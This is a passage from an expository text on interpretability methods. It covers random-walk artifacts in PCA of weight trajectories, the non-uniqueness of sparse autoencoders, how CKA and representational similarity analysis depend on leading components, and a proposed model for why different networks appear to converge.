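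Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the weights of a ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet and found that the spectrum of principal components resembled that of a random walk, except that the first component had more variance. This excess suggests that the weights moved in a consistent direction, but a random walk is enough to explain the smooth curves in the other components.

The theorem requires an ordered series in which each point is the previous one plus an independent step. Role averages and activations for unrelated images have no such order, so the theorem doesn't undermine the earlier examples. It could matter when researchers track an average activation across checkpoints or over the turns of a conversation. As a control, they can compare the path with simulated random walks of the same length, or analyse the steps instead of the positions. In the small example, the three steps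 contribute equally, so analysing them removes the apparent leading direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

PCA gives at most one component per unit, and all components are perpendicular. A layer that stores features in superposition has more feature directions than units. Sparse autoencoders are designed for this case. They reconstruct a layer's activations using a much wider hidden layer in which only a few units are active for any input. Each hidden unit has its own direction, and the directions need not be perpendicular. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) uses 16,384 directions, with a sparsity setting of 128, in one analysis of image representations.

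Sparse autoencoders are also biased towards high-variance features because they are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error. In the table, leaving out direction B adds 9 to that error, while leaving out C adds 1. Lampinen and colleagues therefore warn that sparse autoencoders may also neglect low-variance features that the network needs.

Sparse autoencoders also lack an advantage of PCA, which gives the same components every time for the same data, apart from their signs, as long as the eigenvalues differ. Suppose a layer has two units and its activations are always one of the four points $(\pm2,\pm1)$. PCA always returns the two axes. A sparse autoencoder with four hidden units, at most two of them active at once, can reconstruct these points perfectly in at least two ways. It can use one unit for each of the directions left, right, up and down, with two active for each input,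 or one unit for each corner, with one active. The random starting weights may determine which solution it learns. To control for this, researchers can train several sparse autoencoders on the same activations from different starting weights and keep only the directions that recur.

Bangachev and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders trained on different models. The sparse codes usually agreed more closely across models than the original activations did. However, the researchers measured agreement by checking whether the same inputs had similar representations in each model. Two sets of codes can agree by this measure without sharing any features, for example when one set is a rotated copy of the other. The result therefore doesn't show that sparse autoencoders recover the same individual features across models or across repeated runs on one model.

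### Do different networks learn the same representation?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they are trained on different data or different kinds of data, such as images and text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Testing it requires measuring how similar networks are when their units don't correspond, and many such measures depend mostly on the leading principal components.

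One widely used measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the inner products between all pairs of inputs in the two networks. For two centred representations with covariance matrices $C_X$ and $C_Y$ and cross-covariance $C_{XY}$, its linear version is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|C_{XY}\|^2}{\|C_X\|\,\|C_Y\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 9, and each has three other directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other network. Their similarity is $81/(81+3)=0.96$, although they share only one direction in four. Rescaling every direction to variance 1 lowers the score to 0.25, and removing the shared component lowers it to zero. Repeating a comparison in these two ways shows how much it depends on the leading component. Rescaling has a drawback, though, because it gives directions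 that contain only noise the same weight as the others.

This also happens after real training in the networks with easy and hard features. Lampinen and colleagues compared these networks using representational similarity analysis, which computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each network and correlates the two lists of distances. By this measure, a network trained on both features was very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. The measure can also underestimate similarity. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks scored as less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy ones. Mehta and Bonner's comparison with human judgements uses the same kind of analysis, so a high score there doesn't show that a network and a person use the same features.

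Lu and colleagues compared how roles were distributed along each component in three language models. Agreement was also strongest for the first component, where the correlation between any two models was above 0.92. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs. A measure dominated by the first component would not show these differences.

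The evidence for convergence also depends on the measure. According to Bangachev and colleagues, Huh and colleagues found that better models shared more of each input's nearest neighbours, but that the trend was very weak under CKA. A later study found that the trend under CKA disappeared after controlling for the models' width and depth. Very wide networks can get a high CKA score even if their activations are random and independent. A simple control is to shuffle one network's inputs, which leaves both spectra unchanged. The inputs then no longer match the other network's, so any similarity that remains can't come from shared content.

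Bangachev and colleagues propose a statistical model that would explain why neighbours agree better than overall geometry. Each input $X$ has a short list of attributes, $Z(X)$, that is the same for every model. A model represents the input as

$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\text{noise},$$

where the columns of $A$ are the model's own directions for the attributes, $M(X)$ contains the strength it gives to each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

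Suppose every input has ten attributes of equal strength, and every representation has a length of about one. If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of two representations is about a tenth of the number of attributes the inputs share. Suppose noise and overlap between the directions can together change it by up to 0.1. An input that shares six attributes with a given input then has an inner product of at least 0.5 with it, and one that shares three has at most 0.4, so the first is closer in every model. But inputs that share one and two attributes can appear in either order. If most pairs of inputs share very few attributes, models can match on near neighbours and still differ on most other distances.

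Some of the model's predictions fit the data. Subtracting the mean and rescaling each representation to length one consistently made different models' representations more similar. Representations from language models and text-embedding models were more similar for common words than for rare ones. The difference grew roughly with the inverse square root of word frequency, as expected if it comes from having too few examples.

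The evidence for the shared attributes themselves is weaker because it comes from sparse autoencoders, which describe any representation as a combination of a few directions whether or not the network is organised that way. Their higher agreement could also arise because sparse codes leave out weak activations, which contain much of the noise. Applying the same sparsity with random directions would help separate these explanations, since if agreement rose just as much, the increase would not be evidence for shared attributes.
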